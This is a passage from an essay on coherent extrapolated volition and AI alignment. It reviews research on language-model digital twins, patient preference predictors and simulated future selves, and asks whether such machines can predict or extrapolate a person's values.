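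This suits Ines better than a verdict from a parliament. Even if there is no final answer about how she should live, an AI can help her compare options and learn new skills. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest judging an AI partly by whether its users can later do without it. But people authorise their helpers using the values they already have. The deferential wife might consent to an AI that reminded her to put her husband first. Laukkonen and colleagues say that rejecting paternalism doesn't commit them to satisfying every preference, so they need a standard for the wife's case that doesn't come from her own choice.

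Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its answers are still correct only if they match what humanity would want, and nobody can find that out without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose a more definite standard, which is to train AI to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. We can test these things now, for example by checking forecasts against what happens.

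The proposals differ on benevolent lies. Many people are happier and more persistent because they overrate their own abilities. If our idealised selves approved of an AI that encouraged such illusions, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would allow the deception, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it.

Kazeev and Phan defend these requirements as things that almost any goal depends on, and point out that extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence. That is plausible for accuracy, since Ines needs correct train times whatever she wants. It's less convincing for a strict rule against comforting lies, because breaking it would serve some goals better. Here Kazeev and Phan also appeal to what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to meet. But this extrapolates our wishes a little, so Kazeev and Phan still partly rely on the method they criticise.

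Their proposal would also leave Ines's main question open. They say that AI should adapt to people's differences over matters such as individualism and family obligation, where no outside test shows that one side is right. An honest and competent AI could correct her picture of university, but it would still have no grounds for telling her how much her uncle should matter.

### Can a machine predict a particular person?

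Yudkowsky's method begins with an accurate model of how someone decides. Researchers have recently tried to build such models with large language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text. They give such a system information about a real person and ask it to answer as she would. They call the result her digital twin.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers used a panel of Americans who had each already answered 500 questions about their personality, background, abilities and economic choices. They created a digital twin of each person by giving those answers to the language model GPT-4.1, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. The 19 preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing a news article to applying for a job.

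The team measured accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a woman answers 7 on a scale from 1 to 9 and her twin answers 5, the error is 2 out of a possible 8, so the accuracy is 75%. The twins averaged 74.8%, only 11.9 points above the 62.9% that random answers scored. When people from the same panel answered other questions twice, their second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy.

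Twins given only 14 basic facts, such as a person's age, education and religion, were about as accurate as twins given all 500 answers. The extra detail did help predict who would answer higher or lower than other people. Even so, the average correlation between people and the twins given all 500 answers was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

On one question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 when the twins had the full information, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. If most people give similar answers, a twin can be accurate while capturing little about the particular person it models. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to show Ines how she differs from other carers.

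Newer models have overtaken the one Peng and colleagues used, so better twins may be possible. But people's own answers vary. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. If someone departs from her usual answer one time in five, a machine that always gives her usual answer will be right only 80% of the time.

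Some participants seemed to simplify their approach, using fewer facts about the patients as they went on, while others' approaches just seemed to vary. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. It should presumably follow a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness, but the choices alone don't show what caused the change.

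### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors could use such predictions when a patient is unconscious and nobody knows what treatment she would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu describe an earlier plan to predict her choice from data about the population. Critics objected that this ignored her own reasons, so Earp and his colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on what she had written, such as emails and social media posts.

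The published results are mixed. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments, roughly the same as relatives. When given five of a patient's earlier choices to learn from, it was right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and further examples made little difference.

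As with the stroke study, we can't interpret the 86.7% agreement without knowing how much the participants differed. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% figure comes from data in which patients' preferences were largely similar, and that it remains unclear whether these models can predict choices that reflect individual differences.

The problem may be how language models use a person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), 20 examples of someone's moral decisions did little to help language models predict her other decisions. A simple statistical learner fitted to the same 20 examples predicted them correctly about 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models mostly failed to use.

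Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes a more basic objection. If the patient's messages reveal what she would want, her family should read them, because training a model on them strips out when she wrote each one, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the messages don't reveal what she would want, the model will still produce a confident answer based on what people in general say, and it is hard to tell from the answer that this has happened.

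Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds and quotes Alice's relevant statements, both for and against, with their dates and sources.

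That seems clearly better in Alice's case. But the dilemma applies less neatly when many pieces of evidence each reveal a little. Alice might never have mentioned life support, but have written a hundred messages about hating to depend on people. A search tool could find them, but her family would still have to judge what they add up to, and relatives aren't especially good at that. A model that was good at it would be neither unnecessary nor unhelpful. Marchegiani's point about confident guesses would still apply, since the family would need to know whether the model's answer was based on the messages or made up.

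Ines can speak for herself, so she could use the search tool on her own past. It might find the message she sent on the day she dropped her evening class.

### Meeting a future self

Some researchers have let people talk to simulated versions of themselves. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as medical school and law school. The system aged each participant's photograph by 30 years, copied her voice and used a language model to invent memories of the life her older self had chosen. Participants talked to this simulated self for at least seven minutes, while a control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

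Among people who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Meeting only one future self seemed to pull people towards that self's option, but these effects were too weak to rule out chance with much confidence. Another group also met a self who had taken a third path, which the system had generated from their goals and values. Eight of the 40 people in that group (20%) chose the new path, while one of the 37 in the control group (2.7%) chose something other than their original two options, so this difference rests on a small number of people.

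The changes are evidence that the conversations were persuasive, not that the new choices were better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues told the language model to describe how each choice could turn out well, so every participant met a future self who was glad. The researchers call the results "simulations, not prophecies". The participants' feelings of conflict about the decision also improved no more than the control group's.

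Such a system's testimony would be of little use to Ines, because it has never lived her life and the contented engineer it portrays would be even less representative than the graduates she found through the university. But it might suggest an option she had not thought of, such as living at home and studying part-time nearby. She could check that idea for herself without trusting the character who proposed it.

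### Advisers who share her values

Ines might prefer advice from an AI that agrees with her about what matters, even if it disagrees about what to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this online with 121 people in Britain and the United States. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

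In one dilemma, a parent has to choose between a promotion and time with the children. For someone who cares most about family, the replies might be:

- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for them.
- Keep the family time, because you will be free for a bigger job later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for them.

When participants chose which adviser to ask, they most often picked the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite choice. It got 40% of the selections, somewhat more than the 33% we would expect if people had no preference. "Opposite" here means opposite to the choice the questionnaire implied, which may not be the choice the participant herself would have made.

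The preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks, and they became more interested in the adviser that matched both their values and the implied choice. They also became less willing to use any adviser. They chose none in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

CEV was meant to guide an AI that acts, so the second figure is more relevant. Park and colleagues conclude that an AI may need to share someone's values to get permission to act for her, but that sharing them is not enough. The first result fits Ines's scores, where she had more reason to heed an adviser who kept her weights than one who had changed them.

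### Predicting answers and improving them

All these predictors are designed to match what people actually say, so researchers can check them by asking the person. CEV requires predicting what people *would* say after learning more and reflecting further, and nobody has those answers to check a machine's predictions against.

A machine could predict Ines's actual answers perfectly and still extrapolate her preferences badly. Suppose one model explains her choices by love for her uncle, and another by fear of being a beginner. Both correctly predict that she will refuse the university place, as she has refused everything else that would take her away from home. But if she knew that beginners at the university soon gain confidence, the first model predicts that she would still stay, while the second predicts that she would go.

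More data might help to tell them apart, such as whether Ines avoids being a beginner even when her uncle is not affected, as she may have done with the evening class. But Yudkowsky's second step is to separate what a person values from what she believes, and several ways of doing that will often fit her behaviour equally well. A machine that picks one is interpreting her as well as predicting her.

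Researchers could test small steps of extrapolation by asking people what they would choose, giving them accurate information and a month to think, and asking again. A machine that predicted the second answers from the first would have shown some ability to extrapolate. The experiment would be useful, but a month of thought would take someone only a short way towards her ideal self, and some of the changes would come from persuasion or noise. A later answer is not automatically wiser if seven minutes with an invented future self can change someone's choice.

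Errors could also build up over a longer extrapolation. Suppose the machine takes twenty such steps, and each has a 95% chance of being an improvement by whatever standard we accept. If the chances are independent, the chance that all twenty are improvements is only about 36%. Ines's actual life can't provide the missing check either. If she goes to university and tells us in ten years how it went, we can compare the machine's forecast with only one of the two lives, as judged by the woman who lived it.
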